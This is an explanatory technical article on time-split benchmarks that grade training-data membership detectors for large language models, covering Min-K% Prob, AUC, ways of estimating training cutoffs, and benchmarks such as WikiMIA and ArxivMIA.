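# Time-split benchmarks for detecting training-data contamination: post-cutoff text as non-members and the ageing of cutoff dates

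## What a time-split benchmark measures

A time-split benchmark is a set of texts, sorted by date, for studying what a large language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini learned from. These models learn by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, their training data, which the developer stops collecting at some point. Researchers treat text from before that point as part of the training data and later text as new to the model. They use the split to grade methods for detecting training data, and to check whether a model scored well on a test because the questions leaked into its training data. The approach dates from 2023 and is still in use in 2026, partly because researchers need only a date from the developer.

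### The membership problem

Whether a particular text was in the training data matters to an author with a copyright claim and to anyone interpreting a test score. Developers could settle the question by publishing the data, but mostly they don't. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found that training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. California and the EU now require summaries of training data, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes early compliance as broad and vague at best.

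OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example. It puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and otherwise lists only kinds of source, such as academic repositories and government resources, so nobody could use it to look up a particular article. It does, however, give the web crawling period as about March 2013 to May 2026, and the latest date of any data collection as 6 August 2026. The EU template requires the crawling period, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. California's law has produced less detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs and gives only a start date, around 2018, with collection still under way.

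A member is a text that was in the model's training data, and a non-member is a text that was not. Contamination is the presence of test material in the training data. A detector is a method that scores how likely a text is to be a member; most papers call it a membership inference attack, a term from privacy research. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) define a member strictly, as a passage that appears inside at least one training document. Under this definition, a non-member can still share a lot of wording with members. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) examined Wikipedia passages from the test portion of the Pile, a public training dataset. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in those passages also occurred in the training portion.

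Testing a detector requires texts already known to be in or out of the model's training data, and outsiders lack this information. With small models, researchers can train the model themselves and choose at random which texts to include. Meeus and colleagues note that this is too expensive for large language models. A few open models, such as the Pythia family, which its developers trained on the Pile, come with their training data, so the labels are certain. But the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, and a detector's performance on it is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a commercial system many times larger.

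If a model's training cutoff is known (the date after which no text entered its training data), any text written later is a non-member, because it did not exist when collection ended. Meeus's group and Shi, Ajith and colleagues used this idea at about the same time. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced WikiMIA, a dated set of Wikipedia articles about events. Both groups treated old text from a source that developers habitually train on as members, and text from the same source after the cutoff as non-members.

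### Two detectors, worked by hand

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow in the training data. The simplest detector, the loss attack, takes this at face value and averages the logarithms of the probabilities over the text. In the notation of Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, for a text x of L tokens:

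$$LL(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

A score closer to zero means the text was easier for the model to predict, which the detector treats as a sign of membership. The detector then compares the score with a threshold to classify the text as a member or non-member.

The weakness is plain enough. A weather bulletin scores well whether or not it was in the training data, because weather bulletins are all alike. Shi and colleagues reasoned that an unseen text will usually contain a few words the model finds very surprising, and that a seen text is less likely to. Their detector, Min-K% Prob, throws away the easy tokens and averages only the k% with the lowest probabilities:

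$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_t \in S}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Here S is the set of those least likely tokens and E is the number of tokens in S. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on a validation set and chose 20.

Take an invented sentence, "The harbour ferry sank off Marlow Point on Tuesday morning", with each word as one token and made-up probabilities:

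| Token | Probability | Natural log |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| harbour | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| ferry | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| sank | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| off | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Marlow | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| Point | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| on | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Tuesday | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| morning | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The log-probabilities add up to about −23.4, so the loss attack gives −2.34. With k = 20, Min-K% Prob keeps two of the ten tokens, "Marlow" and "harbour", and gives (−6.21 − 4.61) / 2 = −5.41.

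If the sentence had been in the training data, and the only effect was to raise the probability of "Marlow" to 0.03 and "harbour" to 0.04, the loss score would move from −2.34 to −1.93, a shift of 0.41. The Min-K% score would move from −5.41 to −3.36, a shift of 2.05. Both shifts come from the same two tokens, but the loss score also averages in the eight tokens that did not change. Averaging over two tokens is noisier than averaging over ten, so labelled texts are needed to test whether Min-K% Prob separates members better in practice.

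Duan and colleagues write both formulas with the sign reversed, so a lower score suggests membership. Meeus and colleagues point out that a passage from the middle of a document had other text before it during training. Its score in isolation is therefore only a rough measure of how well the model learned it.

### AUC and TPR at 5% FPR

Suppose a detector scores ten texts with known labels:

| Group | Scores |
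|---|---|
| Members | −1.6, −1.9, −2.2, −2.5, −3.1 |
| Non-members | −2.0, −2.6, −2.8, −3.0, −3.4 |

AUC is the probability that a random member outscores a random non-member. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The members at −1.6 and −1.9 each beat all five non-members, those at −2.2 and −2.5 each beat four, and the one at −3.1 beats one. That makes 19 wins out of 25, an AUC of 0.76. Coin-flipping would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.0. (The name is short for "area under the curve", the curve being the one that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves.)

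AUC averages over every threshold, including impractical ones. An accusation of copying requires a threshold that rarely flags non-members, so papers also report the true positive rate (TPR) at a 5% false positive rate (FPR), meaning the share of members caught when the threshold wrongly flags 5% of non-members. The toy example has only five non-members, so a single false alarm would give an FPR of 20%, and the detector must make none to stay within 5%. The threshold therefore has to be −2.0, the highest non-member score. The detector flags only texts that score above it and catches two of the five members, or 40%. If the highest-scoring non-member had scored −1.5 instead, AUC would have fallen to 0.68 and TPR at 5% FPR to zero.

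This fragility also affects real benchmarks. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) tests commercial models on 120 members and 120 non-members, but reserves ten of the non-members for its detector. A 5% limit allows only five false alarms among the remaining 110, so a few unusual texts can decide the result.

The two measures can also rank detectors differently, so readers need both. On WikiMIA passages of 32 tokens, Yi and Li found that Min-K% Prob had a higher AUC than the loss attack on Pythia-6.9B (0.695 against 0.635) but detected slightly fewer members at 5% FPR (13.2% against 13.7%). On OPT-6.7B, another open model, the two had similar AUCs (0.611 and 0.603), but Min-K% Prob detected 16.3% of members and the loss attack 10.5%.

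### What access a detector needs

The loss attack and Min-K% Prob both need the probability of every token in the text. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights, but commercial services typically return only generated text. For example, Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for token probabilities, according to the company's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page.

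Text-only detectors cannot read a model's word probabilities directly, so they estimate them from samples. Yi and Li give the model the opening of the text, sample the next word repeatedly, compare the samples with the real next word, then move along one word and repeat. Rare words are hard to measure this way. "Marlow", with a probability of 0.002, would turn up about once in 500 samples, and Yi and Li took only 100 samples per word on open models and 10 on commercial ones, where every query costs money. Their method therefore gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. Niu and colleagues use such samples to estimate the text's average log-likelihood, and compare how it changes when known members or known non-members precede the text. On a time-split set, their method caught 42.0% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku,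 though only 22.1% on the Claude model. Both methods use some of the benchmark's labelled texts, so they depend on the date labels both to run and to be scored.

Papers name these levels of access inconsistently, so two "black-box" results may not be comparable. Shi and colleagues and Meeus and colleagues use "black-box" for access to token probabilities. Yi and Li, like Niu and colleagues, call that "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for access to text alone, which Meeus and colleagues call "no-box".

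### Grading detectors and comparing test scores

The discussion so far has been about grading a detector. The date labels are treated as the correct answers, and comparing the detector's scores with them gives a measure of its performance, such as AUC.

The same split can also be used to test a model directly, without a detector. If an examination publishes new questions every month, the model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff can be compared. If it correctly answers 70% of the older questions and 50% of the newer ones, and the two sets are equally hard, contamination is a plausible explanation. This comparison requires only the model's answers, so it works on any commercial service. It is also useful because, as Wan and colleagues found, no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports.

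### The two assumptions

Both uses depend on the assumptions that the dates give correct labels and that the two groups differ only in membership.

Labels can fail on either side. A post-cutoff text is a non-member by logic, provided the cutoff is right. An old text is a member only by a guess about the developer's habits: the developer probably trained on Wikipedia, but a filter may have dropped that particular page. The effect on AUC is easy to work out. Let e be the share of supposed members that never entered the training data, and d the share of supposed non-members that did. If the mislabelled texts are otherwise ordinary, then

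$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1 - e - d)\,(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

Labelling members as non-members, or the reverse, makes a good detector look worse than it is. If a tenth of each group is mislabelled, a detector with a true AUC of 0.80 scores 0.74. Once newer models have trained on all of the texts labelled as non-members, the benchmark has expired for them, and even a perfect detector scores 0.5 if every member label is correct.

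The more worrying problem is that a time split can inflate a detector's score. Old and new texts differ in topic, vocabulary and style, a difference known as temporal shift, so a detector may score well by recognising a text's age rather than its membership. Published results give good reason to suspect this. On date-split Wikipedia text, Shi and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.67 for Min-K% Prob on Pythia-2.8B. Duan and colleagues got 0.51 on a Pythia model of the same size when they drew Wikipedia members and non-members from the Pile's own training and test portions, with no date separating them. The two studies also used different passages and versions of the model, so other factors may have contributed to the gap. But *CheckMIABench* (2026) supports the same suspicion. It sampled both groups from the Pile according to whether Pythia had reached them by a late step in its training, and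 found that no detector scored significantly above 0.5 on any Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Comparisons of test scores have the same problem. If examiners set harder questions after the cutoff, a model's score will drop there even without contamination.

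## Finding the date at which a model's training data ends

A time-split benchmark needs one cutoff date, but a model usually has several. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra there are at least four:

| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | Stated knowledge cutoff |
| About May 2026 | End of web crawling |
| 6 August 2026 | Latest collection of any training data |
| 3 September 2026 | Release on the EU market |

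The stated cutoff appears in *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on new biomedical papers and lists the cutoff dates that developers publish. The other three come from OpenAI's training summary. A news article from July 2026 is a non-member according to the stated cutoff but may be a member according to the summary.

The stated cutoff is mainly a guide for customers to how recent an event they can ask about. The labels of a time-split benchmark depend on the training cutoff, which here means the latest date on which training data was collected. The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model actually reflects a given source. A model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and news, and researchers have to measure them.

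### Which dates developers publish

Stated cutoffs are easy to find. *BioStudyBench* lists one for each of its eight models, from September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. The date of the latest training data is harder to find, and companies do not always distinguish between the two.

Anthropic draws the clearest distinction between a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff", up to which the data runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 these are January 2025 and July 2025. An earlier 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gave both dates for every model in its main table, with August 2025 and January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and February 2025 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* mixes the two kinds of date in a single list.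 It says Haiku 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025, which is its training data cutoff, and Sonnet 4.6 on data up to August 2025, which is its reliable knowledge cutoff. The help page therefore puts the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data five months too early.

The newer documentation is less helpful. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* showed one date, June 2026, for all four current models and referred readers to Anthropic's Transparency Hub for the two cutoffs. The hub's October edition (Anthropic, 2026) gave no cutoff for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 or Fable 5.1, but gave May 2026 for the older Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says the latest data for Opus 5 was collected in July 2026. Anthropic released the model on 23 July.

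Such summaries, which EU law requires, are the best public source for the latest date of a model's training data, because the template includes that date. According to the European Commission, the requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027. By late 2026, AIAL, which grades the summaries on its site *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 of them and listed 46 models without one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. Some summaries are vague about the date. AIAL notes that for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives no exact latest date and does not indicate whether training continues on new data.

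Subtracting a fixed lag from the release date also doesn't work, because the lag varies between models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives August 2025 as the end of both the crawl and all other data collection, more than three months before the December release. For GPT-6 Astra, the gap was four weeks.

Using too early a date can put members among the non-members. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which tests models on repairing crashes in the Linux kernel, split its bugs at January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's training data runs to July 2025, so it may include discussions and fixes of bugs from the months between. *BioStudyBench* was more careful and took only papers first made public after June 2026, the latest stated cutoff among its models. But OpenAI was still collecting some data for one of them, GPT-6 Astra, in early August. The web crawl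 for that model had ended in May, so the overlap is probably small.

### Dated versions of the same document

Even a correct end date for a model's training data does not show how well the model reflects each source. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that most closely matches the model.

They started with about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For the opening 512 tokens of every version they computed the perplexity, which is the loss attack's average log-probability turned into a positive number:

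$$\text{PPL}(x) = e^{-LL(x)}$$

Text with lower perplexity is easier for the model to predict. The ferry sentence from the earlier example has an average log-probability of −2.34, which gives a perplexity of 10.4. After training raised the probabilities of "Marlow" and "harbour", the average rose to −1.93, which gives a perplexity of 6.9.

Cheng and colleagues then averaged the perplexities for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and rescaled the monthly averages P to run from 0 to 1 for each model:

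$$R_m = \frac{P_m - \min P}{\max P - \min P}$$

The effective cutoff is the month where R reaches 0. The articles are the same in every month, so a dip in R mostly reflects which wording the model learned, not which subjects are easy to predict. The dip barely moved with only 100 articles, but 50 were too few.

For models trained only on the Pile, the dip fell in March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. For RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA model, the dip came in mid-2019, even though its developers had included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

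To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for near-copies of the articles and matched each to its closest monthly version. They found two causes. The first is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. A Common Crawl release from 2023 includes Wikipedia versions going back to 2016, and over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. The second is that deduplication, the step in which developers remove repeated text, missed many copies, including a pair in one dataset that differed only in whitespace. Older versions therefore appeared several times, while the 2023 copy of Wikipedia held each article once.

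Even deliberately removing Wikipedia can fail. FalconRW's training data excluded everything from Wikipedia's own site, but the model still has an effective Wikipedia cutoff around January 2020 because other websites republish the articles. Repetition can also help the developer. The Pile includes its 2020 Wikipedia copy three times, which helps explain the sharp dip. In a Pythia model trained on a deduplicated Pile, the dip was earlier and less sharp.

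A benchmark builder who took RedPajama's effective cutoff of mid-2019 as the end of its training data would label almost four years of possible members as non-members. The effective cutoff is more useful for choosing members, since it shows which version of an article the model is most likely to have learned.

The method also works, though less neatly, on sources that grow by adding new documents. When measured on 500 *New York Times* articles per month, perplexity rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web data ends. The method requires token probabilities, so researchers have used it mainly on open models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeated the Wikipedia measurement on five more open models.

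### Questions about dated events

For commercial models, the alternative is to ask about events from different dates and find the date after which the answers are no longer right. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,713 questions on news from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week.

They sampled about 80,000 news items, grouped them into stories, and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft about 8,400 questions. People then selected the questions that nobody could have answered before the event, such as "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?" A question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 did not qualify, because the festival is always on 5 May. Each model under test could reply that it did not know. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and agreed well with two human graders on a sample of 500 questions (Cohen's kappa, which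 corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83).

To find where performance changes, Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in date order and applied PELT, an algorithm that divides a series into segments. In its usual form for shifts in an average, PELT chooses the number of cuts m and their positions to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\;\sum_{i \in \text{segment } j}(y_i - \bar{y}_j)^2 + \beta m$$

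where y is a score, ȳ is the average within its segment, and β is a penalty for each extra cut. Without the penalty, the algorithm could cut wherever two neighbouring scores differed. Take the invented scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. As one segment they average 1.0 and the squared deviations add up to 8. Cutting after the fifth score gives averages of 1.8 and 0.2, and the deviations drop to 1.6. With β = 1 the total is 2.6, and no other set of cuts does better, so the algorithm reports one changepoint.

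Pęzik and colleagues compared the results for 35 models with the developers' stated dates and with the date each model gave when asked. A selection:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 |
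| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Mar 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021, Apr 2022 |

Asking a model for its cutoff date is close to useless, even with newer models. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, GPT-5.5 gave June 2024 as its cutoff, but its stated cutoff was 1 December 2025.

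Most of the measured dates fall before the stated cutoff, by ten months for GPT-OSS-120B and seven for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These gaps do not prove that the developers overstated their dates. The two Llama 3.1 models have the same stated cutoff, but the smaller one's performance drops six months earlier, probably because a small model retains less about events that its training data mentions rarely. Refusals can also be a misleading sign of where the training data ends, because a developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if the data includes later text. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions after its last changepoint.

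Both effects make the data seem to end earlier than it does, which is why Pęzik and colleagues describe their estimate as the earliest probable cutoff. Stated dates can also be too early. GPT-3.5 Turbo's last changepoint came seven months after its stated cutoff, which suggests that its training data included some later text.

PELT found more than one changepoint in 22 of the 35 models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such models may have several partial cutoffs, with the main body of data ending at the first drop and later training adding a smaller amount of more recent data.

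The results give some reason to doubt that a changepoint marks the end of a stage of training. Eleven models from nine developers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, have their first changepoint on 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training at the same time. A more likely cause is something the models have in common, such as a change in the difficulty of the questions or in the web data that all the companies use. Grok-4 shows no drop in early 2023, but a model that knows the news very well might answer harder questions just as accurately. The dates of the final drops vary much more between developers and are better evidence of when data collection ended.

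CutoffBench, a public website that Pęzik and colleagues compare with their own work, tests models with questions about sports and financial data. It marks answers right or wrong and looks for a single point at which accuracy passes a threshold. This is simpler to automate, but it assumes one cutoff per model and covers a narrow range of text.

*FutureBench* (2026) studies how models respond when a supplied passage conflicts with what they learned in training. Its older questions cover events up to April 2024 and its newer ones cover events from November 2024 onward, leaving a six-month gap. It also tests each model on each question without the passage, to see which ones the model can already answer. This test is sensible for studying knowledge, but it cannot replace a cutoff date in a membership benchmark, because a model may fail to answer a question about an article that was in its training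 data.

### Text that arrives late

Any stage of a model's training can bring in text from after the main web crawl. Pretraining, the longest stage, uses text from the web and other large collections. Many developers follow it with mid-training on a smaller, selected set of documents, which may be newer. Post-training then uses example conversations, human ratings and practice tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

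According to GPT-6 Astra's summary, OpenAI used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (subject to users' settings), material written by hired professionals, and synthetic text from earlier models. Any of these could have supplied text newer than the web crawl, but OpenAI does not say which continued until August. People paste articles into chatbots, so a July article could have entered the training data through a conversation even though the web crawl had stopped.

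Updates after release are another risk. Nobody can change the weights of a model that users have already downloaded, so its training data cannot be later than its release date. With a commercial service, the same name can come to refer to a newer model. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each of its full model identifiers refers to a fixed set of weights. Short names for its older models, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, move to the most recent version. Even when the weights stay the same, changes to the software around a model can slightly alter its behaviour.

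The EU summaries may lag behind such changes. Under the European Commission's rules, a developer that trains a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers "all subsequent releases", so a later release under the same heading may have been trained on data from after the summary's August date.

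Training data also contains too little text about the last months before a cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years, in follow-up stories, encyclopedia entries and passing references. A crawl that ends two months after an election collects the first reports and little else. This is one reason why a model can do badly on events from before its training cutoff, and why Anthropic published a reliable date as well as a training data date. Member labels are also less reliable for pages from the last few months, because the crawler is less likely to have collected any particular one before the crawl ended.

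All of these tests require web search to be off. A model that can search may look up the answers to questions about yesterday's news, so its answers aren't evidence of what it was trained on, and a text-only detector would mistake a retrieved passage for a memorised one. The tester should send requests directly to the model's API with no search tool attached, because telling the model not to search, as the user in the GPT-5.5 thread did, is not enough.

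### Choosing a safe date

Event questions and perplexity curves tend to place the end of the training data too early, so they are a poor basis for choosing the date after which texts count as non-members. Documentation is better, provided the benchmark builder uses the latest date in it. A builder could choose the date for the first release of GPT-6 Astra as follows.

1. Find the latest plausible date for any training text. OpenAI's summary gives 6 August 2026, more than three months after the stated cutoff. Where a developer publishes no such date, the release date is the best substitute. Claude Opus 5, with data from the same month as its release, shows that this is not excessive caution.

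2. Add a margin. It allows for mistakes in the documentation and for texts that circulated before their official publication date. There is no standard length. Going four weeks past the release on 3 September gives 1 October 2026, which is also eight weeks after the last data collection. By early December this leaves about nine weeks of text for non-members. Starting at the stated cutoff would give seven months, but more than three of those months fall before collection ended.

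3. End the members early. Stopping six months before the stated cutoff, at the end of October 2025, avoids most of the thinly covered period. This leaves an eleven-month gap between the groups, which increases temporal shift, so a builder may reasonably accept less certain members in return for a smaller gap.

4. Check the date with questions about unpredictable events from October and November, with search off. A few correct answers prove little. In one check by Pęzik and colleagues, a model got full marks on 7.9% of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, through guesses and grading errors. A clearly higher share would mean that later text had reached the model and the date must move. A low score is only weak reassurance, for the same reasons that measured cutoffs come out early.

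5. Record the full model identifier, the dates of the queries and the tool settings. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that means writing claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 and not the short name. A new version needs its own date, and a benchmark that compares several models must begin its non-members after the latest safe date among them.

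## Building the benchmark from Wikipedia events, arXiv abstracts and other dated text

After choosing a safe date, the builder needs texts from before and after it. They should come from a source that developers habitually train on, that keeps producing new text, and that reliably dates each item. Wikipedia, the preprint site arXiv, question-and-answer forums and patent databases roughly meet these criteria, but their dates mean different things.

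### WikiMIA

Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. For non-members, they automatically retrieved event pages created after a cutoff of 1 January 2023. For members, they took event pages from before 2017, because open models such as LLaMA, GPT-NeoX and OPT came out after 2017 and were trained on copies of Wikipedia. They give this date as "before 2017" in one sentence and "pre-2016" in another. They then removed pages with little prose, such as lists and timelines.

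Only 394 new event pages were left, so the benchmark uses 394 randomly chosen old ones to match. Non-members are usually scarcer than members in a time split, because they have had only months to accumulate.

The benchmark uses only event pages because a page created in 2023 about a medieval king may repeat sentences that have been online for years, while a page about something that happened in 2023 should be mostly new. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) quote some of the texts in *Fine-tuning Can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. The non-members include pages on the 95th Academy Awards, the 2023 Tokyo Marathon and an octagonal flying object over Montana in February 2023. The members include a page on the 2014 European Aquatics Championships.

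Shi and colleagues cut the texts to 32, 64, 128 and 256 words and scored each length separately because they found short texts harder to classify. They also had ChatGPT paraphrase every text to see whether a detector could still recognise a reworded member.

In these first tests, from 2023, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72 over five open models, against 0.67 for the loss attack. AUC rose with the length of the text and the size of the model. Paraphrasing the texts lowered Min-K% Prob's average only slightly, from about 0.72 to 0.71. Shi and colleagues took this as a strength of the method, but it is also slightly suspicious, because a detector that relied on memorised wording should do noticeably worse once the wording changes.

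### ArxivMIA

In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built the ArxivMIA benchmark from arXiv abstracts. It has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, each set with 400 abstracts from computer science and 600 from mathematics. The non-members date from 2024 or later. The members come from the arXiv part of RedPajama, the dataset that Liu and colleagues say was used to train the models they tested, TinyLLaMA-1.1B and OpenLLaMA-13B. This is better evidence of membership than in WikiMIA, whose members come from a source that was only probably in the training data.

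Liu and colleagues expected arXiv abstracts to be harder to detect than Wikipedia events for two reasons. Abstracts have fewer copies online, so each one appears less often in a model's training data. They are also complex and written for specialists, which the team thought would make them harder to memorise.

Experiments by Shi and colleagues support the first reason. When they planted test questions in a model's training data, the questions that appeared more often were easier to detect. The second reason is more doubtful. In the same series of experiments, the planted questions became easier to detect as the amount of ordinary text around them grew, apparently because unusual text stands out and models memorise it better. Models might therefore memorise a dense mathematical abstract better than a routine account of a swimming championship.

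Scores were lower on ArxivMIA. The loss attack had an AUC of 0.451 on TinyLLaMA and 0.491 on OpenLLaMA, and Min-K% Prob had 0.455 and 0.492. The best result, 0.603, came from Liu and colleagues' own detector, which uses the model's internal activations.

The difficulty of detecting training data cannot by itself explain the TinyLLaMA scores. A detector that finds no trace of training should have an AUC close to 0.5, and 0.451 is too far below that to be chance on a test set of this size. The new abstracts were easier for TinyLLaMA to predict than the old ones, so the two groups must differ in something other than membership, and here that difference lowers the detector's AUC.

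### Forum posts, patents and full papers

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs*, built StackMIA from the 20 largest sites of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Members come from threads whose question and answers all date from before 2017, and non-members date from January 2023 onward. The benchmark uses only the opening post of each thread, because model developers may arrange the answers in different orders, and it excludes posts with formulas or code. The non-members come in monthly batches of about 2,000, so someone testing a newer model can start from a later month. Posts are dated by when the user first submitted them, but Stack Exchange allows later edits, so an old post can contain new wording.

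A patent's priority date is usually that of the first application for the invention, and publication normally follows about 18 months later. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, used both dates to build PatentMIA, a set of Chinese patents from Google Patents. Its 5,000 non-members have priority dates after 1 March 2024, and its 5,000 members have publication dates before 1 January 2023. Both choices are cautious, since the non-members were first filed after the cutoff and the members were already public before it.

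But it also limits the non-members to patents published within about six months of first filing, because the benchmark came out in September 2024. The members had no such limit, and patents published that quickly may differ from ordinary ones.

ArXivTection is much smaller. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built it for *DE-COP* to test their detector, which asks a model to pick a real passage from among three paraphrases. It contains passages of about 128 tokens from 50 papers, half from 2023 and half from before 2022. They left 2022 out of their companion set of books because some models' training data covered part of that year. LLaMA-2's data, for example, ran to September.

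| Benchmark | Date that makes a text a non-member | Evidence for members | Size per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Page created after 1 January 2023 | Likely source | 394 pages |
| ArxivMIA | Abstract published in 2024 or later | Known training set | 1,000 abstracts |
| StackMIA (test subset) | Post submitted after 1 May 2023 | Likely source | About 4,100 posts |
| PatentMIA | Priority date after 1 March 2024 | Likely source | 5,000 extracts |
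| ArXivTection | Paper published in 2023 | Likely source | 25 papers |

Labels are more reliable when the training set is known, but the benchmark then works only for the few models trained on that set. For commercial models, the builder usually has to rely on sources that were probably in the training data. Even when the set is known, the builder needs to check that it contains the specific passage. For example, some developers might keep only the part of a paper from its first section heading onward, which would remove the abstract from that copy.

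### Choosing the date field

A builder who downloads records in bulk has to decide which date to sort by, and the names of the fields are not always a reliable guide. arXiv offers at least these:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| "published", in the search interface | Submission of the first version |
| "updated", in the search interface | Submission of the version retrieved |
| "datestamp", in the bulk interface | Last change to the record, including corrections by staff |
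| Version history, in the bulk format arXivRaw | Each version of the paper |

A builder selecting non-members from arXiv needs the date each paper's first version was submitted. If an author posted a paper in 2019 and arXiv added its journal reference in November 2026, the record's datestamp would be November 2026, and a builder who relied on it would label a seven-year-old abstract as unseen. arXiv's documentation page *Open Archives Initiative (OAI)* warns that datestamps do not match submission dates and that the bulk interface cannot select papers by submission date, so a builder has to download the records and filter them afterwards.

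Metadata fields can also change meaning without notice. In a thread on arXiv's developer forum, *API Response has incorrect "updated" date* (Rutar, 2025), a user noticed that one paper's "updated" date had moved from January to September although the paper had no new version. Another user asked for the three newest papers in quantum physics and got papers from 2020. arXiv's staff had fixed the sorting three days after the first report. Anyone who collected "new" abstracts during that time without checking each date could have put members in the non-member set. In an earlier thread, *created timestamp in OAI-PMH* (2025), a user complained that the "created" field in one bulk format now gave the date of the current version.

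A page chosen as a member because it was created before the cutoff may contain text added later. For Wikipedia, the builder can fetch the page as it stood on a chosen day, as Cheng and colleagues did to measure effective cutoffs. WikiMIA's published procedure selects old pages by creation date, with no mention of fetching earlier versions.

### How many texts are enough

If a detector is useless, every ordering of the texts is equally likely, and its AUC will differ from 0.5 only by luck. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For m members and n non-members it is

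$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

With one member and one non-member, the AUC can only be 0 or 1, so it is always 0.5 away from chance, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.5. With 394 texts on each side, the standard error is 0.021. With the 120 members and 110 non-members on which Yi and Li tested commercial models, it is 0.038. A useless detector scores within two standard errors of 0.5 about 95% of the time, so it could easily score 0.57 on Yi and Li's set.

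WikiMIA's 394 a side is the best case. Longer extracts need longer pages, so the sets shrink with length, according to the counts that Ye and colleagues give:

| Length in words | Members | Non-members | Standard error at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 387 | 389 | 0.021 |
| 64 | 284 | 258 | 0.025 |
| 128 | 139 | 111 | 0.037 |
| 256 | 51 | 31 | 0.066 |

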